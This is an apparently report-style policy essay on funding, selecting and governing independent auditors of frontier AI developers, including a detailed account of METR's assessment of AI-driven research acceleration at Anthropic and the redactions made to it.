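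AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that promotes audits and plans to run only pilot audits itself. Its co-founder Miles Brundage is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI takes computing credits but no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Brundage disclosed in *The Launch of AVERI* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it credits. Unlike METR, AVERI accepts donations from developers' non-executive staff. Brundage said in Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may well be right, but staff often own shares in their employer, and a damaging audit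 could lower the value of those shares.

Two of AVERI's other donors have an interest in what it recommends. Fathom, a non-profit, campaigns for licensed private verifiers, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company wants audits that check compliance with its own standards. No donor provides most of AVERI's money.

Outside evaluators still do a minority of published evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers had done 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate.

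The table compares the main ways to appoint and pay an auditor.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | Developer | Developer | Winning the next contract |
| Competing licensed verifiers | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Attracting developers who want an easy audit |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | The insurer's wish to keep the developer as a customer |
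| Philanthropy | Donors and evaluators, if the developer agrees | Donors | Keeping donors, and keeping access |
| Government testing | Government | Taxpayers | Politics, and access where testing is voluntary |
| Industry levy or pool | The fund | Developers jointly | Developers' influence over the fund |
| Assignment by a regulator | Regulator | Developer or a fund | Lobbying of the regulator |

### A fixed fee

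The smallest reform is to pay the auditor the same whatever it finds. Apollo already insists on this. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, also covers result-dependent pay in its proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Every audit scheme should include this rule, since it costs almost nothing and stops a developer from paying extra for a pass.

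An auditor on a fixed fee still has a reason to please the developer, because it wants the next contract. A longer appointment protects the auditor better from this pressure. If a developer had to appoint its auditor for five years and could neither dismiss it early nor reappoint it, the auditor's findings could not affect its future audit fees from that developer. The auditor might still want other developers to think it is easy to work with.

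A long appointment also suits the continuous evaluation that Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls for. But the auditor may become too friendly with the developer's staff. Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore proposes rotating assessors after a set period, as listed companies in Britain must rotate their financial auditors.

### How many clients does a revenue cap require?

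Another way to limit an auditor's dependence is to cap the share of its income that may come from any one client. If all clients pay the same fee, an auditor with *n* clients gets 1/*n* of its income from each, so a 15% cap requires at least seven clients and a 10% cap requires at least ten.

There are few developers to divide among audit firms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies with published safety policies. If each hired one auditor, and auditors had no other income, either cap would leave room for only one audit firm, because two firms would need fourteen clients even under the 15% cap. That firm would depend little on any single developer, but a regulator would find it hard to shut down the only auditor. If each developer had to hire two auditors, the 24 contracts would be enough for three firms under the 15% cap or two under the 10%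 cap.

Unequal fees make the problem worse. If one developer's audit costs three times as much as each of the others, its auditor needs 18 clients to comply with a 15% cap and 28 to comply with a 10% cap.

Auditors can also meet an income cap by earning more from other sources. An auditor paid $2 million for an audit needs a total income of about $13.3 million to meet a 15% cap, or $20 million to meet a 10% cap. FAR.AI's rule is stricter than either because it counts all developers together, so FAR.AI needs $9 from other sources for every $1 developers pay it. It can meet this requirement because it has generous donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that it secured those commitments in 2025 alone. A new commercial auditor without such donors could not follow the same rule.

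A very large firm could easily meet any cap on the share of its revenue that comes from one client. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has formed a partnership with the consulting company Accenture to create an evaluation practice. Accenture's revenue is tens of billions of dollars a year, so even a very large audit contract would be a tiny part of it. But the people who run the evaluation practice could still depend on one developer for most of their work, much as Arthur Andersen's Enron partners did. A cap should therefore apply to the unit that does the audit as well as to the whole firm.

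### Private verifiers that compete

Some scholars see competition for developers' business as an advantage. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which the state sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators. The policy analyst Dean Ball calls a similar idea "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

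AI Frontiers argues that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that rules written in advance cannot keep up with the technology. Private verifiers, it argues, are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve and update their technical standards. The state keeps control of the goals and can hold the verifiers accountable.

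The argument depends on whether the state can observe the outcomes. If the goal is to reduce fraud by people using chatbots, a regulator could compare fraud losses among each verifier's clients every year and withdraw the licence of a verifier whose clients did badly. But if the goal is to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, every verifier has a perfect record until the first disaster. Developers would have little to compare except price, speed and the chance of failing the audit, and verifiers would face the same temptation to be lenient as New York's vehicle-testing stations. A licence can set minimum requirements, but verifiers that meet them can still compete to be the most lenient.

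Certification would be optional under Ball's proposal, but *Liability for misuse of models* explains that a certified developer would gain protection from civil lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. This protection could persuade developers to accept oversight that no legislature has the votes to impose. It would also make a false pass more valuable to the developer and remove some of the lawsuits in which lawyers might discover that the pass was false.

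Hadfield and Ball both advise AVERI, and Ball co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with Brundage and others. Yet the paper warns of a significant risk that audits become "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate. It says payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but it recommends no payment model yet because there is so little evidence about the alternatives.

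### Letting insurers appoint the auditor

The Institute for Law and AI, in its essay for AI Frontiers, proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead of letting them choose their own verifiers. An insurer that covers a dangerous developer too cheaply loses its own money, so it has reason to assess the danger accurately, whether by sending in its own staff or hiring an auditor.

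Relying on an insurer's assessment has an advantage over paying an auditor directly, because the insurer has to pay when the insured harm occurs, even if nobody ever learns why its assessment was wrong. An auditor suffers for a false pass only if someone discovers it.

Insurance and inspection have been combined before. Koivula and Tlaie recall that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars, medical devices and much else. Insurers can do something similar for ordinary AI accidents. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes a policy that HSB, a division of the insurer Munich Re, has begun selling to small and medium businesses. HSB's examples of claims include an AI-managed ventilation system that makes a floor slippery and a chatbot's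 installation guide that causes water damage.

Rare catastrophes are much harder to insure because an insurer has no past claims to base a price on and because its loss is capped at the policy limit. Suppose a developer's model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays out at most $1 billion. The insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year, while the expected damage is $100 million. Even if the insurer knew the exact odds, it would have no financial reason to spend more than $1 million a year on removing the danger, so it might buy a far weaker audit than the public would want.

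Insurers could also compete on leniency, because the developer still chooses its insurer. If accidents were frequent, a careless insurer would soon lose money on claims. But in the example above, an insurer that charged half the proper premium and never sent an auditor would have a 98% chance of getting through twenty years without a catastrophe. It would look more efficient than its careful rivals and take their customers. Koivula and Tlaie support insurance in the long run, but they too think it is harder to use here than in the car industry, because AI risks are systemic and global.

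Several proposals try to fix these problems:

- Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory disaster insurance programme involving a government agency. It would cover developers of models trained with more than a set amount of effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods used. They would pay a fee for each training run, based on the same measure. This solves the problem of shopping for a lenient insurer. But if the fee depends mainly on compute, a careful developer pays about as much as a careless one, and an audit makes little difference to the price.
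- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money that a separate legal entity holds in safe assets, the developer pays them interest, and they lose the money if a defined catastrophe happens. The money is there when people need it, but investors still have to price an event that has never occurred.
- Making developers share liability for one another's disasters, an idea that Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses, would give each a reason to monitor the others. They might set up a mutual insurer, as many large US law firms have done. This would give developers a say over their rivals again, along with the conflict of competition that the owner-use ban exists to prevent.

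Mandatory insurance could pay for many useful audits of ordinary risks. It is a poor choice as the only source of audits for catastrophic risks, at least until the insured sums are much closer to the possible damage. It also fits badly with Ball's proposed protection of developers from lawsuits, because a developer that cannot be sued for a harm doesn't need to insure against it.

### Donors and governments

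Philanthropy paid for much of the existing expertise before anyone else would. Donations free an evaluator from relying on the developer's fee but make it dependent on donors, and there are few large ones. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports AVERI and FAR.AI. Under its old name, it recommended a grant of about $2.2 million to Apollo, according to its page *Apollo Research general support*. It also gave a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that funding in the field was significantly more concentrated than chance would explain.

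Many of these donors give because they worry about AI, so an evaluator might feel pressure to find something worrying. That is the opposite of the usual bias, and it would at least give developers a reason to complain and produce evidence. Donors can also stop giving whenever their interests change, so charity is better suited to developing new tests than to paying for audits that the law requires every year.

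Government testing removes the auditor's dependence on fees and donations. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where risks were severe and uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. The paper recommends that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could run tests that only require putting questions to the model, and could review a company's security and management under public supervision.

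The comparison shows how governments divide the work, but Stein and colleagues do not claim to measure directly how effective that division is. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or EU might need hundreds of employees for the job. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, while its American counterpart had substantially less.

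Governments have conflicts of interest too. A government may want its country's AI companies to beat foreign ones, or need their models for its army. Ministers can also cut the budget of a testing body that embarrasses them. Public testers would be most useful for tests that involve national secrets, and as a second opinion on private audits.

### A levy with its own selectors

A levy makes developers pay for assessments without letting them choose the assessors. In the version that Koivula and Tlaie propose, the leading companies would pay 0.05% of their general-purpose AI capital spending into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Based on 2025 figures, each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Two contributions at the upper end would together exceed the UK institute's annual budget.

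The two authors would ask the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, perhaps by expanding one it already has. Leading developers and philanthropists established that existing fund in 2023 with over $10 million for safety research, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. An independent non-profit would run the new fund, but contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked the fund's choice of assessor could stop paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, shows the limits of voluntary funding. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Board and cannot take it back, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the Board still relies on Meta to top up the trust, which Meta can decline to do.

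Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require developers to pay an evaluation fee in advance to a fund administrator that neither developers nor auditors could help govern. Auditors would submit plans for each evaluation, and a committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing prices. A developer could object to the chosen auditor over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not propose a friendlier one. The fund would also keep a reserve to pay for repeat evaluations, and neither the developer nor the original auditor could block them.

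This is the most complete of the proposals, and it covers both who chooses the auditor and who pays. Some of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and might benefit from such a fund, though that doesn't make the design worse. The precedents it cites only partly support it. US companies must fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects financial auditors, but they still hire and pay the auditors themselves. Drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, but the agency itself does the reviews. Congress must renew those fees every five years, after the agency negotiates with the industry over matters such as review deadlines. So a company can keep some influence over an assessor even when the law forces it to pay.

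The fund would have great power over auditors because it would be the only customer for compulsory audits. An auditor that offended the committee could lose all of this work at once, not just one client. Published selection rules, a right of appeal and some rotation among qualified auditors would help.

A regulator can also assign auditors without a fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, called a "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays in both cases. An AI regulator could appoint the auditor itself and have the AI company pay. In the laboratory experiment on social audits, auditors were less lenient when the firm no longer chose them, and there was no further detectable effect when the firm also no longer paid them. A legislature that can manage only one reform should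 therefore start by taking the choice of auditor away from the firm.

### The plan to assign credit raters

Congress once ordered almost exactly this reform, but it was never carried out. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get a top rating for a package of mortgages from one credit-rating agency could try another. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to have a new board, instead of the bank, choose the agency that gave each new product of this kind its first rating.

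The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, was weaker. Section 939F required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to study the matter for up to two years. The SEC then had to set up an assignment system "as necessary or appropriate", using the Senate's design unless it decided that an alternative would serve investors better. The SEC's staff delivered their study in December 2012 and recommended a round-table discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC never adopted an assignment system, and issuers still choose and pay their raters.

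Opponents objected that agencies that received work by assignment might have less reason to improve, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for one that the government endorsed. Both objections are serious and would also apply to an AI scheme. The first is a good reason to take the quality of past work into account, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. But the SEC could leave things as they were just by continuing to study the plan, without refuting it or finding a better one. Meanwhile, public anger about the crisis faded, but the agencies and banks kept their interest in the outcome.

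The Italian law on municipal auditors left less room for delay because it took the choice of auditor away from mayors and fixed when each town would switch. A law on AI audits could likewise name the body that assigns auditors and set a date after which an audit by a firm the developer chose no longer counts. If that body was not ready by then, a simple draw among qualified auditors could replace it. Developers that wanted a better system would then have a reason to help build one.

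## Writing the audit contract: outside ties, access and publication

Even if a regulator chooses the auditor and a common fund pays it, the auditor may own shares in the developer or have designed the safeguards it will judge. The developer may also control which records the auditor sees and how much of the result reaches the public. The audit contract has to settle these points. Financial auditors and product certifiers have had rules on most of them for years, and an AI audit contract can borrow many of those rules.

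### Advising the client

ISO/IEC 17065, the standard that ENERGY STAR's certification bodies must meet, bars a certification body from designing, making, installing, distributing or maintaining the products it certifies. This rule is much like the owner-use ban, but the standard also bars the body from offering consultancy to its clients, which the owner-use ban allows. Both of the standard's restrictions also cover the rest of the same legal entity and any organisation it controls, so the body cannot avoid the consultancy ban by moving its consultants into a subsidiary.

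A separate company with ties to the certification body may still offer consulting, but the body's managers, and the staff who review evidence and decide on certificates, must not take part in that company's work. The body also may not suggest that certification will be quicker or cheaper for clients who hire those consultants.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the equivalent standard for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 builds on it for AI. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is stricter in one respect, because it bars these bodies from offering management system consultancy to anyone, not just their clients. If a related company has advised a client, the standard recognises a two-year gap between the advice and certification as a safeguard.

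The US Congress dealt with the same problem after Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lists services that the auditor of a listed company may not sell to that company, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing, management functions and the design of financial information systems. The auditor may sell it other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee of independent directors approves them in advance.

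A list like this would suit AI audits better than a general ban on consulting, because people will disagree about where consulting begins. The contract could bar the auditor from building the client's safeguards or monitoring tools, writing its safety framework, or running the internal tests the client relies on when deciding whether to release a model. The auditor should still be able to explain a fault. If a filter misses dangerous requests written in Portuguese, the auditor can report this to the developer, but someone else should design the new filter.

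General proposals are a harder case. METR prototyped an approach for matching safeguards to a model's measured capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies built on that idea. People who helped invent a type of policy may be slow to notice its flaws. But disqualifying anyone who had published such a proposal would exclude many of the people who understand the subject best, so disclosure is probably enough.

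### Shares and joint business

Under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, an accounting firm is not independent if the firm, a member of the audit team, or that person's spouse or dependant owns even one share in the client. Anthropic now accepts a similar principle for AI. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) lists what Anthropic looks for in an evaluator, including no equity in the company being evaluated and no financial or operational dependence on that company.

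AI researchers may find this harder to comply with than accountants do, because former employees of a private company often hold shares they cannot easily sell. A contract could give them until the next opportunity to sell and bar them from auditing that company in the meantime.

A ban on shareholdings also misses some financial ties. Anthropic's post names Accenture as one of its evaluators. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a joint business group to bring Anthropic's Claude models to Accenture's corporate clients. Accenture could therefore lose money if an evaluation damaged Claude's reputation, even if it owned no Anthropic shares. A separate SEC rule bars an auditor from going into business with its client but lets it buy the client's products as an ordinary customer. An AI audit contract needs this rule as well as the ban on shareholdings.

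### Staff who change sides

An auditor who hopes to work for the client has a reason to please it. Sarbanes-Oxley bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. People also move from AI developers to auditors, so Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions.

The SEC's rule for that second direction fits AI fairly well. A former employee of the client can join the audit firm at once, but must stay out of any audit that covers a period when they worked for the client. A researcher who left a developer in June could therefore audit a model that the developer began in August, but not one it was training in May. The boundary is less clear than in accounting because developers reuse code, data and sometimes whole models. To be safe, a drafter might extend the exclusion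 by a year.

Sarbanes-Oxley also requires the partner who leads an audit to hand it over after five years, and SEC rules then keep that partner off the client's audit for another five. The firm can stay. EU law generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions. Rotating people rather than firms is more practical for AI, because a developer with three possible auditors would soon run out of firms. ISO/IEC 17065 adds an easy safeguard against overfamiliarity by requiring someone who took no part in the evaluation to make the final decision on a certificate.

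### Choosing the methods and getting the evidence

A developer can keep an honest auditor from finding a problem by choosing what the auditor examines. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures and criteria, and change the scope when something unexpected comes up, instead of confirming that the company did well on tests it had picked.

Financial auditing has a useful rule for when a company stops its auditor from examining something important. The auditor must qualify its opinion or decline to give one, so the company can't refuse access and still get a clean opinion. US law also prohibits a company's directors and officers from misleading the auditor in order to make the accounts misleading. An AI audit contract could make a false statement to the auditor grounds for ending the audit and publishing the reason.

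The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. It is meant to make these terms common, so that each evaluator doesn't have to negotiate them separately with a company that can choose a more accommodating evaluator. A standard of this kind must either prohibit a given arrangement or ask the evaluator to disclose it. Disclosure works well when readers can adjust for what they learn. If an auditor owns shares in the developer, readers can discount a favourable report but don't know by how much, so owning shares should be prohibited. Free computing from the developer is easier to defend with disclosure alone, because testing a large model can be very expensive and the developer already has the computers.

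Deep access creates duties for the auditor too. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers working directly on an unreleased model may know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. This should reassure developers, but it also means that few colleagues can spot a mistake.

An evaluator can avoid all these negotiations by testing only publicly available models. METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 without the companies' involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The developers could not edit the findings, but METR could see only what an ordinary user could see.

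### How far the auditor took the developer's word

Two audit reports can have the same conclusion but be based on very different evidence. Readers can tell such reports apart by their AI Assurance Level, a four-level scale (AAL-1 to AAL-4) from Brundage and colleagues.

At AAL-1, the auditor can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, it sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

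Suppose a developer claims that no employee can copy its most capable model without a second person's approval. An AAL-1 auditor might read the policy and ask the security team whether people follow it. An AAL-2 auditor might also go through the access records and interview engineers the company had not picked. An AAL-4 auditor has to rule out deception, so they would need to establish that the records were complete and unaltered. That is much harder, because the company runs the computers that produce them.

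The levels do not measure how safe the developer is. An AAL-2 audit can find very poor security at a company that gets a very favorable report from an AAL-1 audit. An audit may also reach different levels on different questions, so the auditor should give a level for each main conclusion as well as for the whole report.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

This autumn METR carried out one of the deepest outside assessments of a frontier developer so far, to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. The speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may advance faster than anyone can check the results.

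Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measures from several stages of training, figures on computing power, and forecasts for a future model. It also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa also says METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

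Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the multiple had been 1.3 or 3. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, with considerable uncertainty.

The evidence that METR could publish rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said the lower figure might be because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

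One incident shows why the contract terms matter. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. A financial auditor would have had to consider whether such a restriction was serious enough to qualify its opinion. METR disclosed the restriction, which is the minimum readers need. Losing the check does not undermine the main estimate, because the division of computing power is a separate question from the speed of research.

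METR also disclosed that a member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Professional rules for American accountants are stricter and require them to leave an audit while they are considering a job with the client. Those rules would have removed one person from METR's team of two or three.

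### What Anthropic redacted, and why

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed information. The evaluators reported that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

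The missing material includes estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms are improving, important intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and of possible research bottlenecks. METR listed these in a table, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also called the redacted details commercially sensitive, according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

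The reason is plausible, because describing which research shortcuts work would help rivals and could speed up the race that worries Anthropic. But almost any informative fact about how a company builds better models could help a competitor, so a company could use this reason to hide most of what an audit of its research finds.

### What a reader can conclude

Two weeks before METR published, Aswad (2026) questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluations would create meaningful oversight. The November assessment gives some reason to think it can.

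In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version of the same report Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Nobody could have made that comparison from public documents, and Anthropic let METR publish it even though it was embarrassing.

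METR also disagreed with the company on a more important point. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR made this criticism despite having free access to Anthropic's models and hoping to be invited back. It did acknowledge that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

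The estimate of twofold progress is harder to assess. A reader can examine METR's reasoning about the benchmark index and see how much the result depends on the assumptions. But METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and there a reader can only decide whether to trust METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be so, but METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

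It is also unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred. A high estimate supports Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, while a low one would keep the company further from its own warning thresholds. Readers therefore can't correct for the company's influence just by adjusting the estimate up or down.

On the AAL scale, this review went beyond METR's earlier AAL-1 work because it drew on internal data and staff interviews from across the company's research. It fell short of a full AAL-2 audit because it covered one question and Anthropic could refuse requests. METR could not have ruled out a determined attempt to deceive it, though nothing suggests there was one.

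### Who controls publication

The terms METR has worked under vary a good deal, even with the same company.

| Work | Developer's power over the report | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it | METR published, and disclosed the condition |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto it or redact any part | No redactions and no changed conclusions |
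| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

The review under a veto was published in full, while the assessment with better terms had much of its evidence redacted. This is probably because METR had seen less sensitive material for the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their review as fairly lightweight and based only on the company's internal report. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an auditor's independence, and a developer could always produce a clean-looking report by showing the auditor nothing sensitive.

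More access does not always lead to heavy redaction. METR examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases it notes. How a developer builds its models may be a more valuable secret than how its agents behave.

OpenAI set out its general terms in a November 2025 post on external testing. Outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they plan to publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay them regardless of their findings. Checking for accuracy is reasonable, since auditors make mistakes and a false alarm can do damage. But much of an audit is judgement, and a company that dislikes a finding such as "the safeguards are weak" can call it a factual error. The contract should let the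 developer submit corrections and leave the auditor to decide whether to accept them.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, would leave more to its members. It says outside assessments can confirm a company's claims and supplement its expertise "where appropriate", and that its members differ in what they want from assessors and how they use them. Flexibility makes sense while methods are still changing, but it also lets each developer decide when to be assessed, and a developer with something to hide would seldom choose to be.

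A contract could protect genuine secrets without giving the developer the last word. The following terms are illustrations:

- The developer may redact only security-sensitive details, personal data and trade secrets, and must give a reason for each redaction.
- It has 14 days to request redactions and correct errors. After that the auditor may publish.
- The auditor writes the conclusions and identifies any that depend on redacted evidence.
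- If the two disagree about a redaction, an arbiter whom they both accepted before the audit decides within a week.
- The developer's board and the regulator receive the full report on the day of publication.
- A redaction made for commercial reasons lapses after a year unless the arbiter renews it.

Under these terms, the public might still not have seen Anthropic's algorithmic estimates in November, but an official could have read them straight away and asked METR how much its assessment relied on them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving full reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, wants Congress to subpoena the full version. A subpoena would provide similar access, but only once, and only if Congress took an interest.

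The auditor should also see the redacted text before publication, in case the cuts make it misleading. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a precedent, since Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for that review.

A developer facing stricter publication rules may show its auditor less. If audits are voluntary, a drafter may have to choose between a well-informed auditor who can publish little and a poorly informed one who can publish everything. Independent oversight requires both access and freedom to publish, so a law that regulates publication should also guarantee access.

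### Would strict rules disqualify the experts?

The obvious objection is that hardly anyone would be left to do the audits. People learn how frontier models work mainly by working for the companies that build them, and many of them have shares, friends or former colleagues there. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would benefit if audits stayed optional, rightly points out that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

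METR's assessment at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Repeating it twice a year at each of the twelve developers with published safety policies would take 660 person-weeks, or roughly 14 people working full time. If a complete audit covered ten questions of that size, the work would take roughly 140 people. The few hundred people at specialist evaluation organisations also have other work to do. Rules that excluded half of them would leave very few to spare, especially as an expert on biological weapons cannot stand in for an expert on computer security.

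The strictest rules should apply to the people with the most influence over the result. The SEC's shareholding rule, for example, covers the audit team, its supervisors and certain others, but not every employee of a large accounting firm. An AI audit contract could likewise bar anyone with shares in the developer or a recent job there from leading the audit or signing the conclusions. A former employee could still explain to the team how the training software works, if the report disclosed the connection and someone else checked any finding that relied on the explanation. Small organisations could also form consortia or subcontract specialist tests, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, so that one expert's conflict of interest does not disqualify a whole team.

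Some rules can also be looser at first. The SEC exempts accounting firms with fewer than five listed clients and fewer than ten partners from rotating their audit partners, provided that the body that oversees auditors reviews each affected audit at least once every three years. Similarly, a young AI audit firm with only one biosecurity expert could keep that expert on a client past the usual limit if an outside reviewer regularly examined the work.

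## Checking the auditor and withdrawing the certificate

A reviewer can keep an audit firm careful only if it can see the firm's work and act when the work is bad. Industries that rely on private auditors have developed several such checks, and most use more than one.

| Check | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A specialist body assesses the auditor's competence and impartiality | The auditor usually pays for it |
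| Government designation | A public authority decides who may issue a certificate that the law requires | Some authorities are laxer than others |
| Inspection of past audits | Inspectors read the files of finished audits | A tidy file can support a wrong answer |
| Random recheck | Someone else repeats the auditor's measurements | Cost, and honest differences between testers |
| Liability | People harmed by a false pass sue the auditor | Compensation comes years later |
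| Loss of licence | A regulator bars the auditor from the work | Hard to use when there are few auditors |

### Accreditation and designation

ISO/IEC 17011 is the international standard for accreditation bodies. These bodies review an auditor's procedures, visit its offices and watch its staff carry out real assessments. An accreditation lasts five years at most, with visits at least every two years, and the accreditation body can suspend, narrow or withdraw it.

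The standard bars an accreditation body from doing the kind of work it accredits. This applies the logic of the owner-use ban to accreditors, and it leaves the same gap, because auditors pay the bodies that accredit them. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which is not allowed to make a profit. The US has several that compete for clients, so an AI auditor there could look for a lenient one. Accreditation also shows more about what an auditor can do than about what it did in a particular audit.

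Government designation is more powerful, since an auditor without it cannot issue the required certificate. But a regulator that withdraws a designation must decide what happens to the certificates the auditor has already issued. The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally keeps them valid for nine months if the authorities see no safety problem and another designated body takes responsibility for the products. An AI scheme needs a similar rule. Otherwise, withdrawing one auditor's designation would leave every developer it had certified without a valid certificate, and the regulator would hesitate to act.

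### Inspecting finished audits

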